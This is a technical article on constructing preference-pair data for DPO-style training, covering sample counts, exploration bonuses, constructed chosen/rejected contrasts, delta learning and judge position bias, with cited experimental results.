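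| Samples | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.33 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.08 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 3.53 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 4.7 |

The gap column rises quickly and then flattens. Going from 2 samples to 10 adds almost two standard deviations, while going from 10 to 64 adds only 1.6. Finding rare behaviours takes many more samples. Catching a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses with 95% certainty takes 299 samples, and 64 samples catch a 0.1% behaviour only 6% of the time.

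A wider gap also makes the label more reliable. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap is 0.56 between two samples and 1.54 between the best and worst of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers the better response 64% of the time at the first gap and 82% at the second. The expected first update is proportional to $2q-1$, where $q$ is this probability, so it more than doubles.

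If tuning halves the spread of rewards, a team needs five samples to get the gap that two used to give. Scoring errors also reduce the gain from sampling more, because the highest-scored response may have been overrated by chance. When the scorer's errors vary as much as the true rewards, the real gap between the top- and bottom-scored responses is only 71% of the figure in the table, or about 2.2 standard deviations for ten samples. These figures apply only if the team pairs the two extremes, which is not always the best choice.

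The number of judgements needed depends on how the responses are labelled. Rating ten responses individually takes ten judgements, but comparing every possible pair takes 45. Generating responses usually costs much less than paying people to compare them, so extra samples make most sense when a reward model can sort them first.

### When the better answer never appears

If a model almost never produces the better answer, drawing more samples to find it is impractical. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that online DPO can fail badly in this situation. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a judge labels them, and DPO trains on all the data collected so far, but nothing encourages the policy to try new kinds of responses.

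The counterexample has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of ½. The reference model generates A with probability $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about 1 in 270,000 when $\beta = 0.01$. A policy that always generated A would score 7/8 after a penalty of 1/8 for deviating from the reference model, which itself scores about ½.

Online DPO starts from the reference model, so both responses in the first round are almost certainly B. A pair of identical responses gives no gradient, so the policy does not change and the next round has the same odds. After 134,000 rounds, there is still about a 37% chance that A has never appeared and the policy has learned nothing. The number of rounds needed grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

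The result shows what can happen in the worst case, and whether the proof applies depends on $\beta$ and the size of the rewards. With these rewards, the proof holds only for $\beta$ below 0.087, which excludes the common setting of 0.1. Rewards ten times as large would raise the limit to 0.87. The counterexample also has no other prompts to learn from, whereas a real model shares its parameters across prompts, so a better habit learned on one prompt can make a rare good answer more likely on another.

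Xie, Foster and colleagues' method, XPO, makes two changes. First, it adds an exploration bonus to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

Each $\tilde{y}_i$ is a response from the reference model. Minimizing the loss with the new term lowers the probability of these responses and raises the probability of others. In DPO, a response's probability relative to the reference model represents its reward, so this shift in effect treats responses that have not been sampled as ones that may be better. If they are not, the next comparisons correct the policy.

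The second change draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model. If both come from the current policy, the algorithm can stop exploring even when the reference model covers the good answers well. With both changes, the number of comparisons needed no longer grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. It grows with a measure of how widely the allowed policies differ in the responses they generate, which is at most 2 in the counterexample. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

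In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three rounds of XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for DPO with the same amount of data. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark that uses a judge model, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO 24.9. Xie, Foster and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift such results by 3 to 4 points. The test also departed from the theory, since both responses came from the current policy and the bonus was zero in the third round.

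The same experiment included a model for which other researchers had drawn eight responses per prompt, rather than two, and paired the best with the worst. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, so extra sampling without the bonus did better than the bonus on one benchmark and worse on the other.

### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

XPO's bonus takes no account of which differences the earlier comparisons have already tested. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that information in a method called DEPO. They represent each response by the average of a frozen model's internal vectors, compressed to 512 numbers, and each pair by the difference $\psi$ between its two responses. A matrix $V$ adds up the outer products of all past differences, starting from a small multiple of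 the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new pair is then

$$b = c\,\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$$

where $c$ sets the scale. Suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix and past comparisons have covered one direction 99 times, each with a difference of length 1. A new pair in that direction gets an uncertainty of $0.1c$, while a pair in an untested direction gets $c$.

DEPO uses this number in the training objective. For each past comparison, it adds a term proportional to $\sigma(u+b)$, where $u$ is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of one response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference model. Training pushes this term up, and the term's slope determines how strongly training raises the response's probability. When $u$ has fallen to $-3$, the slope is 0.045 without the uncertainty bonus and 0.25 with $b = 3$. The bonus can therefore help a response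 recover if training made it unlikely on little evidence.

At the default setting, however, $b$ is about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the slope by at most 2%. The uncertainty measure therefore probably explains little of DEPO's gain.

After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. POPO, an earlier method whose bonus has the same form but leaves out the uncertainty, scored 40.1%. The reported spreads were 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the gain over DPO looks reliable and the gain over POPO less so. On LiveCodeBench, where test cases determine which of two programs is better, DEPO raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's success rate on medium problems to 18.8%, compared with 14.5% for DPO. On hard problems, the two were a point apart. By one measure, DEPO's pairs also spread over 81% of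 the available dimensions in the compressed space, compared with 73% for DPO.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested where the two responses should come from, and their result conflicts with XPO's theory. When the current policy wrote both responses, the final win rate was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21. When the previous round's policy wrote one and the original model wrote the other, the figures were 91.7% and −2.63. They argue that beating the original model is too easy, while two responses from the current policy require the judge to make finer distinctions. The mixed set-up also replaced the current policy with an older one, so the test does not isolate the effect of the original model. The two findings could both hold if an older model helps when the current policy has stopped producing the answers worth comparing, but wastes comparisons when the current policy's own samples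 still vary in quality.

### When chosen and rejected responses converge

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them itself. The best and worst become a preference pair for DPO, and the improved model repeats the process. Because the same model writes both responses, the worst response improves along with the best.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the difference between chosen and rejected responses in Llama-3.1-8B over four rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs so that the model's own judging errors would not distort the trend. The score gap shrank to about a ninth of its starting size, and the internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses grew steadily more similar.

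They explain why this weakens training with a DPO counterpart of the bound for reward models in *When Distance Distracts*. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\lVert \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

As the representations converge, the update shrinks towards zero. The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, although real text changes one token at a time, and the constant $C$ can differ from pair to pair. The proof therefore describes a tendency but does not predict when training will stall. Training did not stall in the experiment, where the self-rewarding model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose in every round, from 11.0% to 19.7%, though most of the gain came early.

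Wang and colleagues' remedy draws the two sides of a pair from different points in training:

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven responses to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses.
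4. If the best of those scores higher than the chosen response, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

Two rounds of this method raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Both schedules involve four DPO runs. Nearly all of the gain came from the old rejected responses, since four rounds without the future model reached 29.1%. The future model made a slightly larger difference to the length-adjusted win rate, which was 27.9% with it and 25.7% without it.

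The size of the gain varied widely between models. The win rate rose from 18.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 32.9% to 33.7% for Llama-3.1-70B. The method also becomes less useful as the model improves, because the original model's worst responses become easy to reject and the pairs again provide only the coarse lessons described earlier. Two rounds are too few to show when that happens.

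### Comparing the remedies

Raising the temperature is the easiest thing to try, but it has a limited effect. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2.0, using a filter called min-p that removes the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent. Even so, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase diversity, so this result is weak evidence about other ways of sampling.

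Changing the prompt makes responses differ more. In verbalized sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for five responses at once, each with its probability. On the Tulu 3 model after DPO, this raised the diversity of poems from 10.8% to about 30%. Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities added more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on simple questions with many valid answers, asking GPT-4o for probabilities reduced the share of answers it covered in 100 attempts from 92.8% to 87.2%.

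Rewording the request is less effective at producing new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses' embeddings spread out much more and the most common idea appeared less often. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build alignment data, lists verbalized sampling among the ways to produce candidates for preference pairs. However, the direct training evidence is for SFT. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used the method to write 1,000 mathematics questions, and models trained on them averaged 36.1% on three benchmarks, against 30.6% for questions from ordinary prompting. Preference pairs add a complication, because a team would normally train on the plain prompt, and a response from the verbalized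 sampling prompt may be very unlikely under it. The pair can then start with a large reference log-ratio in either direction.

Active querying means choosing which comparisons to send for labelling, usually those whose outcome the model predicts with least confidence. It reduces the number of labels needed, which matters most when people provide them, but it cannot make similar samples differ. Zhang, Tang and colleagues describe one such method from 2025 as provably efficient but focused mainly on choosing prompts.

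| Choice | Cost | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| More samples per prompt | Generation and scoring grow with the number of samples | Best and worst of eight instead of two: +4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, −1.8 on Arena-Hard (Xie, Foster and colleagues) |
| Higher temperature | Almost none, but text becomes less coherent | Most pairs stay similar even at 2.0 (Jiang and colleagues) |
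| Asking for several responses at once | Little, but the responses may be unlikely under the plain prompt | Nearly three times the diversity in poems; training gains shown for SFT only (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) |
| Exploration bonus | An extra loss term with a weight to tune, over several rounds of labelling | 2 to 5 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 in 8-billion-parameter models (Zhang, Tang and colleagues) |
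| Rejected responses from an older model | Extra generation and scoring | Win rate up by 10 points at 8 billion parameters and by 1 point at 70 billion (Wang and colleagues) |
| Active querying | Extra scoring before labelling, in return for fewer labels | Mostly theoretical, and mainly about which prompts to choose |

To find out which of these it needs, a team could run a small trial, drawing eight responses to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them all and comparing the scores within each prompt. If the scores vary widely, drawing more than two samples per prompt will fix the problem. If all eight responses are good, the prompt is too easy and the team should replace it. If all eight are bad, the model rarely or never produces the answer it needs to learn from. An exploration bonus might find that answer after several rounds, but taking the chosen response from a stronger model or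 editing one by hand is usually quicker.

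## Building a known difference into each pair

Even with more samples or an exploration bonus, sampling leaves it to chance whether two responses differ in a useful way. A team can instead create the difference by producing one response in a way that should make it better and the other in a way that should make it worse. It then labels the first as preferred, without using a judge. The label is only as reliable as the method used to produce the pair, and the responses may also differ in unintended ways.

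### Contrasting prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), an early method for building a known difference into each pair, was a response to weak judges. It gives an example in which a user wants help insulting someone in public. Two responses sampled from the same prompt both helped the user, yet LLaMA-7B, acting as the judge, preferred one by 58% to 42%, a wider margin than it gave to about 60% of its pairs.

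RLCD stands for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. It builds a pair in three steps:

1. Write two versions of the prompt that differ only in a short description of the reply, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other.
2. Have the same model answer both versions.
3. Label the answer to the positive version as chosen and the other as rejected.

A reward model then trains on the pairs as usual. The two versions should differ only in the description, because any other difference would appear in every pair and the reward model could learn that instead.

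Yang, Klein and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs labelled by people. When LLaMA-7B produced the training data, the RLCD reward model matched the human labels on 64.4% of the helpfulness pairs, compared with 60.6% for a reward model trained on judge-labelled pairs. On harmlessness, the figures were 52.4% and 35.6%, so the RLCD model did barely better than guessing and the model trained on the judge's labels did worse than guessing.

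RLCD also tested a version in which the model relabelled the same responses. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original construction labels in 86% of comparisons, on both harmlessness and helpfulness. With a 30B model producing and relabelling the data, that fell to 55% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, and the relabelled version won 64% of comparisons on story outlines. Construction labels are most useful when the available judge is poor. With a good judge, contrasting prompts are still a convenient way to produce responses that differ, but the judge should check the labels.

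### Revising one response

Two separately written answers can differ in length, structure and tone as well as in the intended quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents CLAIR, a method meant to limit these side differences. The model in training writes a response, which becomes the rejected one. A stronger model then revises it to improve clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen one. In one of the paper's examples, the revision keeps the outline of an answer and corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from 2 to 3. For the South African question, a reviser could change only "Jacob Zuma" to "Cyril Ramaphosa", so the model would not also learn from the pair to write 31 more words.

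The CLAIR paper compared four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, measuring the share of distinct tokens in each pair that appeared in both responses. The overlap was 43% for CLAIR, 39% for two samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the model being trained), 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a new chosen response from scratch, and 18% for UltraFeedback's existing pairs. CLAIR's revisions are therefore "minimal" only relative to the other methods, since more than half of the distinct tokens in a CLAIR pair still appear in only one response.

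CLAIR produced the best results of the four. The top model gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The dataset with new GPT-4-turbo responses is the important comparison, because the same strong model wrote the chosen side in both. A stronger writer cannot explain CLAIR's advantage over it. (The 7.65 points also depend on a new loss, which controls whether the probability of each response rises or falls, so they do not measure the effect of the data alone.)

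Light revision also makes the update from each pair smaller, because the text the two responses share mostly cancels out, but more of that update concerns the intended change.

### A larger model against a smaller one

The simplest method is to have a larger model write the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family write the rejected one, so that model size decides the label. This requires no special prompts or reviser. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that such pairs can improve a student (the model in training) even when neither response is better than what the student already writes, because the student learns from the difference, or delta, between them.

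In a small formatting experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, while using pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. The model had learned to write more headings from examples that contained fewer than it normally wrote. It had not learned a limit, so a built-in difference can push a model far past the point where more is better.

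Geng and colleagues then applied the method to Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Its original preference data used responses from strong models and scores from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. The replacement data used the same prompts, with responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3B model itself averaged 57.5, about the same as the student before this training. Pairs from clearly weaker models helped less. Preferring Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averaged only 45.8, over the 0.5B model raised the student to 59.3.

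To find out how large the difference should be, Geng and colleagues trained the student on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. The student's performance rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before. In both cases, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are far better than the student's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

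Model size is a noisy label for which response is better. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's response to the 1.5B model's in 80.5% of pairs, but training on GPT-4o's labels instead did not help (the average was 62.9, compared with 63.4 using size).

They also prove that the effect can occur in a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between that direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$ belong to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the model that supplies the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ to the one that supplies the rejected labels. Training improves the student if

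$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the two teachers points towards the student's existing errors. With $\alpha_0 = 0.8$, $\alpha_c = 0.5$ and $\alpha_r = 0.3$, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%. The left side is 0.072, so the student improves as long as $e$ is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and $e$ is close to zero. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors, however, in which case the condition is harder to meet.

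The recipe also raised OLMo-2-7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data. The Allen Institute for AI later used it for Olmo 3, with Qwen3 32B generating the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The gap between these models is much wider, and the chosen responses come from a strong model, so Olmo 3 is evidence that the method is practical, but not that weak chosen responses are enough.

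### Rejected responses from smaller models

When a team already has good chosen responses, it only needs a source of rejected ones. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* found, using Qwen2.5 students of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, that smaller models supplied better rejected responses than the student's own mistakes, which might seem the obvious source.

In the programming experiments, each student was trained first using SFT on 75,752 problems with GPT-4o solutions that had passed their tests, then using DPO on 24,248 other problems. For each DPO problem, the chosen response was always the same verified GPT-4o solution, and every rejected program failed at least one test. Only the model that wrote the rejected program changed. The score is the average success rate over four sampled solutions to each of 5,000 new problems.

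The 14B student scored 60.2% after SFT on GPT-4o's solutions. DPO against its own failed programs lowered this to 58.2%, and DPO against failures from the original Qwen 14B, before SFT, lowered it to 59.6%. Failures from Qwen models of 0.5B to 7B raised it to between 61.6% and 62.6%. Across the four student sizes, failures from all 18 smaller Qwen sources gave higher scores on this measure than both kinds of same-size failure.

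In a further test on the 14B student, the researchers replaced the original model's failures with those of Llama-3.2-1B a quarter at a time. The score rose at every step, from 59.73% to 61.58%, 62.04%, 62.67% and 63.28%. With a similar mixture using Qwen 3B, the score rose from 59.58% to 62.63%. The steady increase makes it unlikely that a quirk in one of the datasets caused the result.

Four controls help locate the source of the gain. The first continued SFT on the chosen solutions, without any rejected ones. The second replaced the real rejected programs with gibberish of the same length. The third used real failures from other problems, renamed their main functions to fit, and kept only those that failed the new problem's tests. The fourth shuffled the code tokens of those reassigned programs so that none could run.

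| Student | SFT on chosen only | Gibberish | Shuffled tokens | Failures from other problems | Matching failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.30 | 57.37 | 57.90 | 58.65 | 58.53 |
| 14B | 60.89 | 60.92 | 61.65 | 61.97 | 62.63 |
| 32B | 64.50 | 64.52 | 65.20 | 65.25 | 65.53 |
| 72B | 65.00 | 65.24 | 65.69 | 66.36 | 67.53 |

At 14B and above, gibberish added almost nothing to SFT. Failed programs for the same problem did better than gibberish, and failed programs for a different problem kept half to three quarters of that advantage at these sizes and all of it at 7B. Even shuffled code was better than gibberish at every size. These pairs therefore teach much about how small models' code generally differs from GPT-4o's, and less about the bug in the particular program.

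The explanation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* depends on how probable the rejected response is under the reference model. Consider a task that asks for the largest number in a list. The wrong program `min(xs)` differs from the correct `max(xs)` in the central idea. The program `max(0, max(xs))` is wrong only when every number is negative, and a pair that contains it teaches nothing about choosing the maximum, because both programs do that. A tuned student's failures are more often near misses like this, which are probable under the reference model.

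Across sources, higher likelihood went with lower scores at every student size, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97. Each correlation rests on only five to eight sources, so an experiment also varied likelihood within each source. Each source wrote eight failed programs per problem, from which an unlikely one, a random one and a likely one were picked. The experiment kept only problems where the three picks passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Unlikely picks beat likely ones for all five sources, by 1.26 points for the 1.5B model (63.14% against 61.88%) and by about half a point for the others.

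Low likelihood cannot fully explain why the smaller models' failures help, though. The unlikely picks from the original 14B model were less likely under the reference model than the random picks from the 7B model. But the student trained on those 14B picks scored 59.9%, compared with 62.1% for the student trained on the 7B model's random picks.

At 72B, the advantage of using a smaller model's failures nearly disappears when the student gives its single most likely solution instead of a random sample. The student scored 68.6% with failures from the best smaller model and 68.3% with those from the original 72B model. On four outside programming benchmarks, the 32B student did slightly worse with failures from the 0.5B and 1.5B models than with those from the original 32B model. On mathematics, failures from the best smaller model gave better results than the original model's at every size,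 but not every smaller model's failures did.

The method does at least save computation. Writing the rejected programs with smaller models took an estimated 0.9% to 50.1% of the computation that the original same-size model needed. The smallest model is not always the fastest. In a timed run, the 0.5B model took 1.22 GPU-hours, more than the 1.5B model's 0.53, because it wrote much longer answers. The 14B model took 2.37 GPU-hours.

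### Does the chosen response matter more than the contrast?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that of the rejected one matters little, which seems to contradict both delta learning and the work on small-model rejects. They collected five responses per prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Geng and colleagues used and evaluated it mainly by its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

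When two datasets had similar quality gaps, the one with better chosen responses scored 7.1 to 8.7 points higher. Widening the gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but this figure overstates the gap's effect because the chosen responses in the wide-gap sets were also somewhat better. When the chosen responses were identical, using worse rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Their theory explains why a good chosen response should help. Suppose one source with probabilities $\pi_w$ writes the chosen responses and another with probabilities $\pi_l$ independently writes the rejected ones. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

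$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the student becomes a copy of the model that wrote the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues infer that a student is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses.

At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, however, the same formula predicts delta learning. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the student is right half the time. The chosen source is right 40% of the time and the rejected source 30%, both less often than the student. The odds of a right answer are 0.67 for the chosen source and 0.43 for the rejected one, a ratio of 1.56. With $\beta = 1$, the student's odds rise by that factor and it ends up right 61% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the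 factor is $1.56^{10}$, or about 83, and the student ends up right 99% of the time. No real run gets that close to the minimum, but the example shows that a small difference between two weak sources can make a student better than both.

The benchmark scores also suggest that chosen responses don't have to be good. Geng and colleagues trained a student on pairs in which a Qwen 3B response was chosen over a Qwen 1.5B response. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 12.2% to 36.1%, although Qwen 3B itself scored only 17.8%. Pan and colleagues trained the same student on pairs of the best and worst UltraFeedback responses, which raised its score from 12.7% to 36.5%. A mixture with 10% of its data from the student itself reached 39.4%. Good chosen responses may still save data, since Pan and colleagues used about 42,000 prompts and Geng and colleagues about 271,000.

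Most of the disagreement comes from how much the student could still gain by imitating the chosen responses. In Pan and colleagues' experiment it could gain a lot, since SFT on the best responses alone reached 35.8%. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the student had already imitated GPT-4o on tens of thousands of problems, and further SFT added less than a point at 14B, so larger gains depended on the rejected responses. In delta learning, imitating responses from weaker models made the student worse, so the whole gain had to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

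The source of the rejected responses matters for a related reason. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over samples from the reference model, because the probabilities always sum to 1. So if the rejected responses are a student's own unfiltered samples, their contribution to the first DPO step averages out, and the step is the same as an SFT step on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds approximately for small $\beta$ when the student keeps generating new rejected responses as it trains. In their test, this form of DPO scored 37.6% and plain SFT scored 35.8%. Their conclusion that rejected responses matter little therefore depends partly on the student generating those responses itself.

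### Whether the chosen answer has to be right

For mathematics, the obvious way to build a pair is to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions on the same 3,500 problems. Nemotron-4B generated both solutions in each pair, and Nemotron-8B was trained on the pairs. Nemotron-8B's average mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, depending on the combination. Preferring a correct solution to an incorrect one raised the score most, and preferring one incorrect solution to another raised it least. Even preferring an *incorrect* solution to a correct one improved the score.

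Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That explains why pairs with two correct or two incorrect solutions can help, but it does not explain well why reversed pairs help too. Swapping the labels of a pair exactly reverses its first DPO update, so if training to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones is useful, training on the reverse should at first do harm. When both directions help, some of the gain probably comes from chance or from an effect of training that does not depend on the labels. In Geng and colleagues' larger test with two Llama models, however, reversing the labels lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2.

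This experiment does not conflict with the one on small-model rejects. Lee, Zhou and colleagues varied whether the answers were correct and took them all from one model, while *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* varied the source model and kept every rejected program incorrect.

They also widened the gap between sources by using s1-3B for every rejected solution and models ranging from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B for the chosen ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, which fits the levelling off in delta learning, but science and programming scores kept rising. Geng and colleagues averaged over many kinds of task, so they would not have seen this split. The rejected source stayed the same, so the chosen responses improved as the gap widened, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

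### When the pairs teach something else

A larger model from the same family is not always better at what the student is being trained to do. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on seven datasets that paired responses from larger and smaller models. The datasets came from five model families, with three for reasoning and four for question answering with search. Each raised the student's average score on its own kind of task. Pairs from a sixth family, ZeroSearch 7B over 3B, lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each take several searches to answer. ZeroSearch models learn to search in an environment simulated by another language model. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two sizes had adapted to environments of different difficulty, so they differed in more than skill. Pairs from SSRL, another method that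 trains without a real search engine, failed in a similar way.

They also checked the size labels in the seven working datasets against the known answers. This was possible only for the 18% to 24% of pairs in which one response was right and the other wrong. In those pairs, the larger model was right about 66% of the time on reasoning and 84% to 89% of the time on search.

Combining several sources does not automatically cancel their side effects. When Sun and colleagues trained on reasoning pairs from three families together, the average was 74.9, compared with 77.2 for the best family alone. Training a separate small set of added weights on each family and then merging the three sets raised the average to 79.3. Differences between families can therefore interfere when they share a training run.

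In safety training, a mismatch between the sources can do more damage. *More is Less* (2025) compared ways of building preference data to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Pairs written entirely by the model being trained consistently worked better than pairs that included responses from people or other models. Using a stronger model's response directly as the chosen one worked especially badly. Training loss fell quickly on mixed pairs, but the resulting models were less safe. Their general abilities hardly differed.

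The suggested cause is that the policy learns a stylistic shortcut. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a typical opening phrase or layout may be enough to tell them apart. This difference is the same in every pair, so its updates add up, whereas the reason for refusing a request changes from prompt to prompt. Once the policy has used style to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses, the gradient weight is small and the policy learns little more about harmful requests.

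The controls in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* suggest that general differences between sources also explain much of its result, though in this case they help the student. A programming student should learn roughly that, to write less like a weak programmer, but a student does not learn which requests to refuse by sounding more like a stronger model. The two results therefore differ mainly because of the task, and a team should not assume that a construction that raised programming scores will also make a model safer.

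### Choosing a construction and testing it

The choice depends mostly on what the student lacks. If it makes identifiable mistakes in otherwise good answers, revision targets them most directly. Contrasting prompts suit a quality that a team can name but not judge reliably. They also keep both responses in the same model's style, so they are a sensible starting point for safety data. For broad improvement, the cheapest option is to pair responses from two sizes of model in the same family. The larger model should be at least about as good as the student, and the two models' average scores should differ by at least half a point on a five-point scale. The team should avoid pairs in which both models are far better than the student. If the student has already learned to imitate verified solutions, the team can keep those as the chosen responses and have a small model write the rejected ones,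 using tests to confirm that they fail.

However the pairs are built, a team should read a few dozen with the labels hidden and have a good judge label several hundred more. Agreement of around 80% between the judge and the intended labels, as in delta learning, is workable. If the judge often cannot tell which response is better, the difference built into the pairs is too small.

High agreement does not rule out a shortcut, so the team should also check how well superficial features predict the label. A simple classifier given only the length, layout and first few words of each response should do little better than chance, unless one of those is the intended difference. If it does much better, the team can match lengths, remove standard openings, or have one model rewrite both responses in the same style. DCRM, which compares the quality gap between two responses with the distance between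 them, can help find pairs that differ a lot but not much in quality.

Small training runs can then test what the student learns from the pairs. SFT on the chosen responses alone measures how much of the gain comes from imitation. Training on reversed labels should make the student worse, and if it improves anyway, the labels do not explain the gain. Swapping rejected responses between prompts shows how much of the gain depends on the particular mistake in each response. For safety or factual datasets, most of the gain should disappear after the swap, because the student is supposed to learn what is wrong with the rejected response to each prompt.

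Finally, the team should measure the quality that the pairs were built to vary in the student's own answers at several points during training, along with length and a few abilities that the pairs do not target. The student with 81 headings per answer had learned exactly the difference in its pairs, and only checking its output would have shown that training had gone too far.

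## Getting labels from a judge that can tell responses apart

Pairs built with a known difference already have a label, but sampled responses need a judge to label them. The model can therefore learn from a difference in quality between sampled responses only if the judge can detect it. For example, a judge whose training data ends before 2018, when Cyril Ramaphosa took office, cannot tell which name is right in the pair about South Africa's president. It still has to choose one, so its verdict depends on the order of the answers, their length or chance.

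When a judge falls back on position, shuffling the order of the responses makes its verdicts act like random labels, so their effects mostly cancel. When it falls back on length or style, the effects accumulate, as they do with the stylistic shortcuts in the previous section.

### What a weak judge follows instead

Lee and colleagues measured position bias in three sizes of PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023. Each model compared each pair of summaries twice, once in each order. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. On those pairs, the largest nearly always chose the first summary and the smallest the second. With the two orders averaged, the largest model agreed with human labels on 78.0% of pairs, the middle one on 73.8% and the smallest on 62.7%.

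Position bias could account for most of that decline. If averaging made the result a coin flip on pairs where a model followed position, the three models were right on about 84%, 80% and 79% of the remaining pairs. The smallest model would then be nearly as accurate as the middle one on pairs where its verdict did not depend on the order, but those were fewer than half the pairs.

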